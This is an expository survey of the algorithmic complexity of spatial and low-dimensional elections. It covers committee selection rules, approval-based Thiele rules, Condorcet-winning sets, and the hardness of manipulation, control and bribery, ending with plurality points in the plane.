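The algorithm never fills more than k seats. Suppose voters v and w share a representative c in an optimal committee, and the algorithm chooses v first. The new member is within d(v) of v, v is within d(v) of c, and c is within d(w) of w. Since d(v) is at most d(w), the new member is within 3d(w) of w. Each new member therefore satisfies everyone who shares v's representative, and an optimal committee has only k representatives. The value of r does not have to be known, because the algorithm can try every value from 1 to m.

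The guarantee concerns distance, so a voter could still rank her representative low if many candidates are at similar distances. Sonar and colleagues also state that achieving a factor below 2 in the plane is NP-hard. Their proof assumes that each voter's fourth-nearest candidate is at least twice as far away as her third-nearest. Where a chain turns a corner, that ratio is only about 1.6, so the proof needs repair before it supports the factor of 2.

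The algorithm uses the voters' and candidates' coordinates. An algorithm given only rankings cannot guarantee a total distance from voters to their nearest committee member within any fixed factor of the minimum, even with two seats, according to *Low-Distortion Clustering with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* (2024). That result covers distances in general, not only in the plane.

Sonar, Suri and Xue's *Fault Tolerance in Euclidean Committee Selection* (2023) studies committees whose members may drop out. The aim is to minimise the largest distance from a voter to her nearest member. The paper considers three problems: finding the best replacements for departed members, calculating how large that distance could be after replacements if any f candidates became unavailable, and choosing the committee for which this worst case is smallest. All three can be solved in polynomial time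 on a line but are NP-hard in two or more dimensions. The paper's algorithms come within a factor of 3 of the optimum for the first two and 5 for the third.

### The average voter

The utilitarian version minimises the sum of the ranks that voters give their favourite committee members. Even with arbitrary rankings, it has a much better guarantee than the egalitarian version. If k members are chosen at random from m candidates, a voter's favourite member has an expected rank of (m + 1)/(k + 1), because the members divide the other candidates in her ranking into k + 1 gaps of equal expected size. With 100 candidates and 10 seats, this is about 9.2.

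Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, give a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this average. They also prove that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better in general, even when a much better committee exists. Assuming that the rankings come from distances does not by itself make the problem easier, because every profile fits some set of distances if the space can have any shape.

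Sonar and colleagues left open the complexity of the utilitarian version in Euclidean space, and no later paper seems to settle it. But their construction with crowds shows that the problem is NP-hard in two or more dimensions. If the formula can be satisfied, some committee gives every voter a member of rank at most 4, so the ranks add up to at most 4n. If it can't, every committee leaves some voter whose best member has a rank larger than the size of a crowd, so the total is larger than that too. The crowds contain no voters, so enlarging them doesn't change n, and they can be much larger than 4n. An algorithm that found the best committee would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied. The same gap rules out approximation within a factor of m^(1 − ε), unless P = NP.

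### Approval ballots

In *An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections* (2021), Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues study voters who approve some candidates instead of ranking them all. In one model, a voter approves every candidate within a certain radius of her position. In another, each candidate has a radius representing a kind of charisma, and every voter within it approves the candidate. In the most general model, both voters and candidates have radii, and a voter approves a candidate if the discs around them touch or overlap.

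Thiele rules score a committee by how many of its members each voter approves. Under plain approval voting, every approved member is worth one point, so finding the winning committee only requires counting approvals. Under the approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, only each voter's first approved member counts. Proportional Approval Voting, also a Thiele rule, gives 1 point for a voter's first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

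Godziszewski and colleagues proved that every Thiele rule with diminishing returns of this kind is NP-hard in the plane. This holds whether the voters or the candidates have radii, even if all the radii are equal. They reduced from the problem of choosing as many coins as possible from a table so that no two chosen coins touch. For the Chamberlin–Courant rule and Proportional Approval Voting, each coin has a candidate at its centre, and there is a voter wherever two coins touch. If the coins have diameter 1 and the voters have radius 1/2, each of these voters approves only the candidates of the two touching coins. Every coin touches two or three others, and a coin that touches only two gets an extra voter at its centre, so every candidate has three approvals.

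For example, take six coins in a ring, each touching its two neighbours, and three seats to fill. Every committee of three receives nine approvals in total. If the committee consists of alternate coins, nine voters each approve one member, and the score is 9 under both the Chamberlin–Courant rule and Proportional Approval Voting. If two members are neighbours and the third touches neither, one voter approves both neighbours, so the score is 8 under Chamberlin–Courant and 8.5 under Proportional Approval Voting. A committee of r members reaches the maximum score of 3r only if no two of its coins touch.

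Godziszewski and colleagues proved the same hardness for minimax approval voting, which minimises the largest number of differences between the committee and any voter's set of approved candidates.

The contrast with one dimension became sharper in 2026. If voters have radii on a line, each voter approves consecutive candidates, and the totally unimodular programme described earlier finds the best committee under every such Thiele rule. If candidates have radii, each candidate's supporters are consecutive voters, and this case stayed open for about ten years. Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, solved it with the help of Google's AI model Gemini, which produced the main ideas of the proof. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty for each seat instead of fixing the number of seats, which makes the remaining programme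 totally unimodular. It adjusts the penalty until the best committee has k members. If the size jumps past k, it combines a smaller and a larger committee into one of size k that scores at least as well as linear interpolation between their scores would predict.

*Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that also works when both voters and candidates have radii. Suppose three voters all approve a, and each also approves one other candidate, b, c or d. If a linear programme elects half of a and half of b, the method can move b's half to a, because everyone who approves b also approves a. After all such moves, the candidates still partly elected can be ordered so that each voter approves consecutive ones, and the older method can then decide which of them to elect. Computing the rules becomes NP-hard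 again in a version of the model based on trees.

### What the experiments showed

Godziszewski and colleagues also mapped where winning committee members tend to come from, using a method introduced in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, an earlier study of ranked ballots. For each setting, they generated 2,000 elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and 10 seats. Some settings placed everyone uniformly in a square, some drew 70% of the points from one cluster and 30% from another, and some placed voters and candidates in different squares that partly overlapped.

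The maps depended heavily on how many candidates voters approved. When each voter approved her ten nearest candidates, all the rules elected too many candidates from the corners of the uniform square, although nothing made those candidates more attractive. This effect was weaker or absent when voters approved everyone within a fixed distance. Godziszewski and colleagues conclude that elections should not require voters to approve a fixed number of candidates.

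The maps for Proportional Approval Voting were almost indistinguishable from those for Phragmén's sequential rule, in which voters earn money at a constant rate and a candidate wins a seat as soon as her supporters can jointly pay a fixed price. Committees under Phragmén's rule are easy to compute, so it may be a practical substitute for Proportional Approval Voting when the aim is to represent different parts of the plane in proportion. But the maps show averages over thousands of elections, so two rules with the same map can still elect different committees in a given election.

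Integer programmes computed exact winners even for the NP-hard rules, in elections with 100 candidates and 10 seats.

### Keeping unwanted sites far away

One committee problem becomes easier in the plane. Suppose a town has to choose k sites for waste plants, and each neighbourhood prefers distant ones. In *When far is better*, Gupta, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) measure a neighbourhood's satisfaction by its distance from the λ-th most distant chosen site, and maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off neighbourhood. The value of λ sets how many of the chosen sites have to be far from each neighbourhood, from just one (λ = 1) to all of them (λ = k).

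For λ = 1, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in the Euclidean plane, although it is NP-hard for general distances. To check whether a distance t is possible, the algorithm draws a disc of radius t around each potential site. A neighbourhood is unsatisfied exactly when it lies inside the discs of all the chosen sites, so the overlap of those discs must contain no neighbourhood. If some three discs have no common point, their sites are enough. Otherwise, all the discs share a region, and the boundary of any overlap consists of arcs, with at most one from each disc. A dynamic programme builds this boundary one arc at a time and checks that each newly enclosed area contains no neighbourhood.

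In the usual problem, voters want a nearby committee member, so a voter is unsatisfied if she is outside all the discs. The region outside many discs has no such simple shape, because it can have any number of separate pieces.

The problem is easy in any space if λ = k, because each site is either far enough from every neighbourhood or unusable. But it is NP-hard in the plane if λ = k − 1, where each neighbourhood may have one site nearby. Gupta and colleagues do not know whether it is easy for fixed values of λ above 1, such as 2.

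### Committees that no majority would replace

A Condorcet-winning set is a committee for which there is no outside candidate whom more than half the voters prefer to all its members. Every profile has such a set with at most five members, so a computer can find the smallest by trying every committee of up to five. Two-dimensional preferences reduce the number of members that may be needed but do not change the problem's complexity class.

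De Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026) proved in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* that four members are enough in the Euclidean plane. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) proves the same bound for Manhattan distance and shows how to find the committee. A vertical and a horizontal line through the median of the voters' coordinates divide the plane into quadrants, and the candidate nearest to the crossing point in each quadrant is elected. In the north-east, for example, the elected candidate is at least as near to the crossing point as any outside candidate, so she must be further west or further south by at least as much as the two differ in the other direction. If she is further west by that much, every voter in the western half prefers her, and if she is further south by that much, every voter in the southern half does. Each half contains at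 least half the voters, so no majority prefers the outsider to the whole committee.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that three members are enough with Manhattan distance if the candidates are the voters themselves, as when a department elects a committee from its staff.

### Squares instead of discs

No paper seems to state how hard the Chamberlin–Courant rule is in the plane with Manhattan distance, but the chain construction shows that the egalitarian version is NP-hard in two or more dimensions. In that construction, the candidates who must be nearest to a voter are all directly above, below, to the left or to the right of her, so their Manhattan and straight-line distances from her are equal. For every other candidate, Manhattan distance is at least as large as straight-line distance, so none of them moves ahead of the nearest ones.

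The same is true of the utilitarian version if a committee earns one point for each voter who ranks a member among her top four. When scores depend on the full ranking, the argument above needs the crowds, some of which are diagonally beside the voters they are meant to influence. Under Manhattan distance, those voters rank these crowds too low. A different placement might work, but nobody seems to have published one.

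The positive results mostly carry over:

- **Extra seats.** The boundaries of two squares with parallel sides cross at most twice, apart from special cases that small shifts remove. This is the property that the local search for discs needs, so (1 + ε)k seats are again enough in the plane.
- **Worst rank.** Small ε-nets also exist for such squares, so the O(m/k) bound still holds in the plane.
- **Distance.** The factor of 3 uses only the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, which is true of Manhattan distance too.

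The proof for approval ballots does not transfer directly to Manhattan distance, because some of its coins touch at slanted angles. The approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule is still NP-hard if voters may have different radii, since each voter in the chain construction can approve only her few nearest candidates. The Manhattan case seems to be open for Proportional Approval Voting.

When λ = 1, choosing distant sites is easier with Manhattan distance than with straight-line distance. As shown earlier, at most four sites can be furthest from some neighbourhood: those with the largest and smallest values of x + y and x − y. With four or more seats, electing these four gives every neighbourhood its most distant site. With fewer seats, a computer can try every committee. The same method works in any fixed number of dimensions d, with 2^d sites in place of four.

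## Manipulation, control and bribery

Since the work of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1989, many researchers have treated NP-hardness as a barrier against dishonest voters and organisers. Although fast algorithms for finding an election's winner are welcome, Elkind and colleagues therefore describe polynomial-time algorithms for rigging structured elections as negative results.

Most of this research concerns three kinds of attack:

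- In coalitional manipulation, some voters know everyone else's ballots and look for ballots of their own that make a candidate p win. In the weighted version, a voter of weight 6 counts as six voters, as a party does when it votes as a block.
- In control, an organiser tries to make p win by adding or deleting a limited number of voters or candidates. Driving supporters to the polls adds voters, and persuading a rival to withdraw deletes a candidate.
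- In bribery, an outsider changes the ballots of a limited number of voters, or of voters whose prices fit a budget.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can prevent manipulation if voters may rank the candidates in any order. When voters' preferences fit along a line, some rules give nobody a reason to lie, but few real elections use them, and organisers can still change the result through control or bribery.

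NP-hardness is a weak barrier because it guarantees only that some elections are hard to attack. Some critics look for attacks that usually work, or that cost little more than the cheapest one. Brandt and colleagues doubt both approaches, because an influential result on how often attacks succeed assumes that voters' rankings are random and independent, and because a campaign manager may be unable to afford many more voters than necessary. Their own criticism is that the intricate elections in the hardness proofs may never occur if real preferences have a simple structure.

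Some of the hardness also arises only because voters are indivisible. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, treat the electorate as a continuum, so an attacker can influence any fraction of a group. Bribery under the Borda rule and control by deleting voters then take polynomial time, although both are NP-hard with individual voters. Kemeny winners remain hard to recognise even with a continuum of voters.

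### Whether dishonest ballots must fit

Single-peakedness describes voters' true preferences, but a manipulator could submit any ranking. Most research nevertheless follows a model that Toby Walsh introduced in 2007, in which everyone knows the order of the candidates along the line and the manipulators' ballots must fit it too. In the plane, the equivalent assumption is that the embedding is known and each manipulator votes as if located at some point in it. This is realistic if voters submit positions instead of rankings, for example through a questionnaire, or if a ballot that fits no position would expose the manipulator. It is less realistic for an ordinary secret ballot.

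The input has to include the order or embedding, because the same profile can have several, and they may allow different dishonest ballots.

Restricting the allowed profiles cannot make a winner problem harder, but it can make a manipulation problem harder, because the manipulators' ballots are restricted too. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) show this with an artificial rule in *The Shield that Never Was*. Under this rule, every candidate wins if the ballots fit no line, so three manipulators can succeed if one approves a and b, another b and c, and the third a and c. If their ballots must fit a line, the result depends on whether a logical formula written into a candidate's name has a solution. Faliszewski and colleagues conjecture that no natural rule behaves like this.

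### Scoring rules on a line

Walsh found that weighted manipulation of the single transferable vote stays NP-hard for three or more candidates even when preferences are single-peaked. With one seat, the single transferable vote is the same as instant-runoff voting.

Scoring rules give points for each place in a ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, and a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing. Weighted manipulation is NP-complete for every s above 0 if voters may have any ranking. If voters' preferences lie on a line, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete when s is strictly between 0 and 1/2, and takes polynomial time otherwise, including for plurality (s = 0), Borda (s = 1/2) and veto (s = 1).

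To see where the 1/2 comes from, suppose the order on the line is a, p, b. Nobody ranks p last, so each voter gives p at least s points and gives a and b at most 1 point between them. If s is at least 1/2, a and b cannot both be ahead of p, so the coalition does best by ranking p first and the stronger rival last. If s is smaller, both rivals can be ahead, and the coalition then has to divide its weight between the ballots pab and pba so that p catches up with both. Finding the right division amounts to the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and is NP-complete.

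If p is at one end of the line, only one ballot that fits puts p first, so there is nothing to divide.

Brandt and colleagues extended this classification to any number of candidates. Manipulation is easy exactly when a single ballot is best for the whole coalition. When preferences lie on a line, manipulation is always easy under veto and plurality, but it is NP-complete under Borda with four or more candidates.

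Adding candidates can also make manipulation easier to compute. Faliszewski and colleagues studied a rule where each voter rejects three candidates and gives the others a point each. They found that when voters' preferences fit on a line, weighted manipulation is easy with up to four candidates, NP-complete with five, and easy again with six or more.

With five candidates in the order v, w, p, x, y, each voter accepts two adjacent candidates. Suppose voters with a total weight of 3 accept v and w, others with a total weight of 3 accept x and y, and the manipulators have weights 1, 2 and 3. If all the manipulators accept p, p gets 6 points. Each manipulator must also accept either w or x, which each already have 3 points and can gain at most 3 more without beating p, so the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight.

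Suppose six candidates are ordered u, v, p, x, y, z, and each voter accepts three adjacent candidates. Any such three that include u or v also include p, so neither u nor v can be accepted by more voters than p. Manipulators who want p to win should therefore all accept u, v and p.

When manipulators have equal weights and the number of candidates is fixed, manipulation is easy to compute even without structure in the preferences, because only the number of manipulators casting each ranking matters. When the number of candidates can grow, manipulating Borda is NP-complete for unrestricted preferences. For single-peaked preferences, Elkind and colleagues report a polynomial-time algorithm by Yang and Guo for one or two manipulators, and list the case of three or more as an open problem.

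### Control and bribery on a line

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. Deciding whether an organiser can make a given candidate p win by adding or deleting candidates is NP-hard in general, because one new candidate may take votes from everybody. On a line, a candidate's first places depend only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore try every possible pair of neighbours for p, since each pair fixes p's score. When adding candidates, they then treat the two sides separately with dynamic programming. This method does not work in the plane, where a candidate at the centre of a ring of rivals can gain votes when any one of them withdraws.

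Their algorithm for approval voting also depends on every rival being either to the left or to the right of p, the candidate the organiser wants to win. Suppose the organiser can add voters, each of whom approves consecutive candidates, and a rival to the right of p is ahead. Only voters who approve p but not that rival can close the gap. The organiser should first add those whose approved candidates extend least far to the left of p, since they help the fewest rivals there. In the plane, a voter's approved candidates can extend in many directions, so there may be no safest voter to add.

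An organiser could also split the voters into two groups that hold separate primaries, with the winners meeting in a final. There are 2ⁿ ways to split n voters, but on a line, Brandt and colleagues can find a split that achieves the organiser's goal, if one exists, in polynomial time for rules that elect the weak Condorcet winners. Their algorithm tries every possible leftmost and rightmost winner of each primary. These four candidates divide the line into at most nine regions. The algorithm then only needs to consider how many voters from each region are in each primary, because those numbers determine where the middle voters are.

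Structure does not help with every form of control. According to Elkind and colleagues, when preferences are structured along a line, making a candidate win by deleting voters is easy under veto but stays NP-hard under Borda.

Bribery has a simple solution on a line for rules such as Kemeny's and Young's, which elect the weak Condorcet winners there. Candidate p is a weak Condorcet winner if at most half the voters have their favourites to the left of p and at most half to the right. In the earlier example with five voters whose favourites are a, b, c, d and e, four favourites are to the right of a, so the briber needs to pay two of these four voters to rank a first.

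If voters differ only in weight, the briber starts with the heaviest, and if they differ only in price, she starts with the cheapest. Brandt and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when voters differ in both. Suppose three voters of weights 1, 2 and 3 all prefer p's only rival, each charges a price equal to her weight, and the budget is 3. The briber needs a weight of at least 3 for a tie and can afford at most 3, so she has to find voters whose weights add up to exactly 3, which is the partition problem again. Two candidates always fit on a line, so this form of bribery is hard in any number of dimensions.

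In the plane, bribery under Kemeny's rule is Θ₂ᵖ-hard because, with a budget of zero, it is the problem of recognising a Kemeny winner. Control by adding or deleting voters is Θ₂ᵖ-hard for the same reason.

### Veto and the candidates who can come last

Under veto, each voter gives a point to every candidate except her last choice, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm proved in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* that weighted manipulation of veto is NP-complete with three or more candidates.

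Under the veto rule, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. When candidates are ordered on a line, only the two at the ends can be ranked last. With three or more candidates, at least one therefore has no last places, so the coalition's preferred candidate p can win only by having none either. The coalition needs to check whether any other voter ranks p last. If none does, it can make p win by ranking p first.

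The same argument explains what happens when a few voters' preferences do not fit the line. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) call these voters mavericks in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*. They proved that with m candidates and at most ℓ mavericks, weighted manipulation of veto takes polynomial time if ℓ ≤ m − 3 and is NP-complete if ℓ is larger. Only mavericks can veto the m − 2 candidates between the ends of the line, and each can veto only one, so with m − 3 mavericks or fewer, at least one of these candidates receives no vetoes. With m − 2 mavericks, every candidate can receive vetoes, and the coalition may have to balance its own between rivals.

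In the plane, voters can rank any of three candidates last if the candidates form a triangle. The earlier embedding of all six rankings has a at (4, 0), b at (0, 4) and p at (0, 0). Voters at (4, 3), with a total weight of 5, rank the candidates abp and veto p. The manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 6. Each can pretend to be at (1, 0), with the ranking pab, or at (0, 1), with the ranking pba.

| Manipulators who veto a | Manipulators who veto b | Vetoes of a | Vetoes of b | Vetoes of p | Does p win? |
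|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | No |
| 2, 4 and 6 | None | 12 | 0 | 5 | No |

Conitzer and colleagues start from whole numbers that add up to 2K. They give the manipulators twice those numbers as weights and let other voters with total weight 2K − 1 veto candidate p. The manipulators can then make p win exactly when the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For example, manipulators with weights 2, 2 and 8 cannot make p win, because those weights cannot be split equally. The proof concerns unrestricted preferences, but it carries over to the plane because all six rankings of three candidates can occur there.

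Having honest voters on a line is not enough to make veto easy to manipulate if the manipulators may submit any ranking. Suppose the candidates are on a line in the order p, a, b, and honest voters of weight 5 have the ranking bap. The manipulators can choose between pab, which fits the line, and pba, which does not. If their weights are 2, 4 and 6, they face the same task as in the triangle.

With more candidates, Euclidean and Manhattan preferences differ, although no paper seems to state this. As shown earlier, any number of candidates can each be ranked last by some voter in the Euclidean plane, but at most four can in the Manhattan plane. With Euclidean distance, the example extends if further voters of weight 6 veto each additional candidate, so the problem is NP-complete for every fixed number of candidates that is three or more. With Manhattan distance and five or more candidates,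 at least one candidate gets no vetoes, so manipulation is as easy as on a line. In d ≥ 2 dimensions with Manhattan distance, manipulation is NP-complete for 3 to 2^d candidates and easy for more.

The table shows the complexity of weighted manipulation when the manipulators' ballots must fit the low-dimensional structure. "Hard" means NP-complete. The results for the planes follow from theorems about unrestricted preferences and from the argument about last places.

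| Rule | Any rankings | Line | Euclidean plane | Manhattan plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Veto | Hard from 3 candidates | Easy | Hard from 3 | Hard with 3 or 4, easy from 5 |
| Borda | Hard from 3 | Easy with 3, hard from 4 | Hard with 3 | Hard with 3 |
| Single transferable vote | Hard from 3 | Hard from 3 | Hard with 3 | Hard with 3 |

Copeland's rule and maximin, both based on head-to-head contests, become hard to manipulate once there are four candidates if preferences are unrestricted. Every profile with four candidates fits in three dimensions, so these rules are also hard to manipulate when preferences are three-dimensional.

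Some control results carry over to the plane in the same way. According to *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013), deciding whether adding or deleting weighted voters can make a candidate win is NP-complete for Borda with three candidates but easy for veto.

This kind of hardness requires very large weights. If 50 manipulators have weights of at most 1,000, groups of them can reach at most 50,001 different totals, and a computer can list them all in about 2.5 million steps. The partition problem is NP-complete only because weights with many digits make the number of possible totals enormous. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) shows that manipulating a veto election with three candidates translates directly into dividing numbers into two groups, so a coalition can use any good method for that problem.

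*When are elections with few candidates hard to manipulate* (2007), an expanded version of the work by Conitzer and colleagues, shows that the weighted results also have a consequence for ordinary, unweighted elections. They imply that manipulation is hard for a single voter who is unsure how the others will vote.

### One dishonest voter with a map

Low dimension can remove a computational barrier to manipulation by a single voter who knows all the other ballots. With unrestricted rankings, her difficulty is the number of ballots she could cast. If her ballot must fit a known embedding with a fixed number of dimensions, a computer can list all the ballots she could cast in polynomial time, as explained earlier. With 20 candidates in the Euclidean plane, there are at most 17,006.

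A manipulating voter can go through the list of ballots she could cast, add each one to the other voters' ballots and compute the winner. If the rule's winner is easy to compute, she can also easily find the ballot that gets her the best result.

This removes the protection against manipulation that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found for their voting rule in 1989. It also removes the protection of the single transferable vote, which is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. It does not help a manipulator under Kemeny's rule, because she could not quickly compute who would win under even one of her possible ballots.

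The method extends to any fixed number of manipulators. With 20 candidates at known positions on a line, at most 191 ballots are consistent with those positions, so three manipulators have fewer than seven million combinations to try. The open problem about three manipulators under Borda therefore concerns profiles where only the order of the candidates is known. For 20 candidates, 524,288 ballots are then single-peaked, and the number doubles with each additional candidate.

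A manipulator who may submit any ranking gains less from the map, since her best ballot may not be on the list.

### Choosing what the election is about

An attacker can also change which axes count, without moving any voters or candidates. *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three issues, each of which is an axis. All voters want universal healthcare and environmental regulation, and a slight majority wants to restrict immigration. One candidate supports healthcare, regulation and immigration, and the other opposes all three. Suppose there are 100 voters and 51 want restrictions. The first candidate wins 100 to 0 when all three issues count, because every voter agrees with her on at least two. If only immigration counts, the second wins 51 to 49.

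Lu and colleagues ask whether an attacker can make a given candidate win under plurality by selecting the issues. This is easy if the number of issues is fixed, because the attacker can try every selection. Ten issues, for example, allow only 1,023 selections. When the number of issues can grow, the problem is NP-complete even with one voter and many candidates, or with two candidates and many voters.

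Finding the selection that gives p the most votes is also hard to approximate. Lu and colleagues show this by a reduction from the independent set problem, which asks for as many points of a network as possible with no two linked. Each of the N points has its own issue and voter. A voter is closer to p than to the rival by N − 1 on her own issue, but closer to the rival by N on each linked point's issue and by 1 on each remaining issue. She therefore votes for p only if the selection includes her issue and no linked one.

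For example, in a chain of three points, selecting the issues of the two end points gives each end voter a balance of 2 − 1 = 1 in favour of p. Adding the middle point's issue changes both balances to −2. The size of the largest independent set is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, so the largest number of votes for p is too.

In practice, a campaign is more likely to make an issue seem more or less important than to remove it. In Estornell, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Election Control by Manipulating Issue Significance*, the attacker sets a weight for each issue, and voters use the weighted distances. Suppose there are two issues, taxes with weight w and immigration with weight 1 − w, and three voters:

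| Voter | Taxes | Immigration | Votes for p if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p closer by 3 | Rival closer by 1 | w ≥ 1/4 |
| 2 | Rival closer by 2 | p closer by 1 | w ≤ 1/3 |
| 3 | Rival closer by 1 | Rival closer by 1 | Never |

Candidate p gets two votes if w is between 1/4 and 1/3. Selecting issues without reweighting them allows only w = 0, 1/2 or 1, and p gets just one vote at each of these values.

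Estornell and colleagues proved that finding such weights is NP-hard even with two candidates, yes-or-no issues and no limit on the attacker's power. The problem is easy when the number of issues is fixed. Each voter's choice between p and a rival switches at a flat boundary in the space of weights, so the boundaries divide that space into polynomially many regions, much as bisectors divide the space of voters. The problem is also easy if voters choose at random, with probabilities that are linear in the weighted distance. The expected number of votes for p is a linear function of the weights, which a linear programme can maximise.

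*Manipulating Elections by Changing Voter Perceptions* (2022) considers attacks that spread misinformation about the candidates' positions. These attacks are hard to plan when voters have diverse views, but easy when polarisation has sorted voters into a few groups with uniform views. As in the earlier models, simpler electorates are easier to attack.

### Voters at uncertain positions

A pollster or campaign may know only roughly where voters stand. In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023) give each voter an interval of possible values on each axis, while the candidates have exact positions. A candidate is a necessary winner if they win for every choice of voter positions within these intervals, and a possible winner if they win for at least one.

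Suppose candidates a, b and c are at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. The first of three voters is somewhere between 3 and 5, the second between 1 and 6, and the third between 6 and 8. Under plurality, the first voter votes for b, the second for a or b, and the third for b or c. In the worst case for b against a, the second voter chooses a and the third chooses c. Candidates a and b then tie, so a can't get ahead of b. The same votes are the worst case for b against c and also give a tie, so b is a necessary winner if tied candidates count as winners.

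For every scoring rule in any fixed number of dimensions, Imber and colleagues test a candidate against one rival at a time. For each rival, they list the rankings each voter might have and choose the one that is worst for the candidate. Because they consider one rival at a time, they can treat each voter separately, and the calculation takes polynomial time.

Possible winners are harder to find, because a single choice of positions has to work against all rivals at once. Finding them is easy for plurality and veto in any fixed number of dimensions. When each voter gives one point to each of her top k candidates, it is also easy on a line, but NP-complete in two or more dimensions for every fixed k of at least 3. If voters instead give incomplete rankings without any spatial structure, finding possible winners is NP-complete for nearly all scoring rules except plurality and veto.

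Manipulators whose ballots must fit the map can be treated as voters whose positions are completely unknown. The algorithms for plurality and veto cover this case because they allow unbounded intervals. A coalition of any size can therefore compute how to manipulate either rule in the plane in polynomial time, provided all its members have equal weight. The hardness of manipulating veto in the triangle example thus depends on unequal weights as well as on the second dimension.

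## Choosing any point and forming stable pairs

A council that sets two tax rates can adopt any pair of rates instead of choosing from a list of candidates, so every point in the plane is an alternative. A point is unbeaten if, against every other point, at least as many voters are closer to it as are closer to the other. Computer scientists call this a plurality point (de Berg, Gudmundsson and Mehr, 2016, *Faster Algorithms for Computing Plurality Points*). The median voter's position is always unbeaten on a line, but in the plane, whether an unbeaten point is sure to exist depends on how voters measure distance.

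### Straight-line distance

With straight-line distance, a point p is unbeaten exactly when no line through p has more than half the voters strictly on one side. If some line does, p loses to a point a tiny step away on that side, at right angles to the line. Conversely, if q beats p, the voters who prefer q or are indifferent make up more than half of all voters, and they all lie strictly on q's side of the line through p at right angles to the direction of q.

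An unbeaten point p requires a lot of symmetry. De Berg and colleagues show that, for an odd number of voters at different positions, p must be at a voter's position, and every line through p and another voter must have equally many voters on either side of p. For example, if five voters are at A (1, 5), B (2, 1), C (3, 7), D (6, 4) and E (8, 2), D is on the line between C and E but not between A and B, so no point in the plane is unbeaten. If B were at (11, 3), D would also be between A and B, and D's position would be unbeaten. Moving B slightly off the line through A and D would again leave no unbeaten point.

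Charles Plott described such symmetry conditions in 1967. A large electorate does not make them easier to meet. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends them to a continuum of voters. If voters rank policies by straight-line distance, every cone with its tip at the unbeaten point must contain as many voters as the opposite cone. When no unbeaten point exists, majority preference typically forms cycles that run through the whole space. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) calls this result McKelvey's global cycling theorem. Whoever sets the order of votes can then lead the council from almost any policy to almost any other.

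A small advantage for the existing policy is enough to prevent this. *On β-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* (Aronov, de Berg and colleagues, 2020) models the advantage by multiplying each voter's distance to that policy, but not to rival points, by a factor β below 1. Suppose three voters form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The centre is about 1.155 from each voter, so it loses to the midpoint of any side, which is 1 from two of them. Multiplying 1.155 by √3/2, or about 0.866, gives 1, and the centre no longer loses. No point in this triangle is unbeaten with a larger β, and for any set of voters in the plane, some point is unbeaten with any β below √3/2. Aronov and colleagues' algorithm finds such a point for n voters in time proportional to n log n. It looks for a point where three lines cross at angles of 60 degrees, none with more than half the voters strictly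 on one side.

### Finding the point and testing it

*Recognizing majority-rule equilibrium in spatial voting games* (Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey, 1991) splits the search for an unbeaten point into finding the only point worth testing and then testing it.

The first task is easy in any number of dimensions. With an odd number of voters, an unbeaten point must be on the vertical line through the median x-coordinate, because any other vertical line has more than half the voters strictly on one side. The same holds for the horizontal line through the median y-coordinate, so the only possible unbeaten point is the coordinatewise median, which takes the median on each axis separately. For the five voters above, it is (3, 4). With an even number of voters, choosing the lines takes more care, but the computation still takes time proportional to dn.

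Testing the point is NP-hard if the number of dimensions is part of the input rather than fixed. Bartholdi and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding, for a set of arrows that start at the same point, whether some direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with at least K of them. Suppose there are five arrows and K is 4. The reduction puts a voter at the tip of each arrow and two more at the starting point. Those two prefer the starting point to any other, so another point beats it only if four of the other five voters prefer that point. Such a point exists exactly when the required direction does. Deciding whether any unbeaten point exists is therefore coNP-complete.

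Bartholdi and colleagues suggest that a policy could survive because nobody can find the alternative that would defeat it. A party could use their algorithm to choose its platform quickly and leave its opponents with an NP-complete problem. This protection requires many issues as well as many voters. With two issues, one can test a platform by rotating a line around its point in the plane and updating the number of voters on each side whenever the line passes a voter, which takes time proportional to n log n for n voters. With d issues, an algorithm by Johnson and Preparata takes time proportional to n^(d−1) log n, which is polynomial for fixed d.

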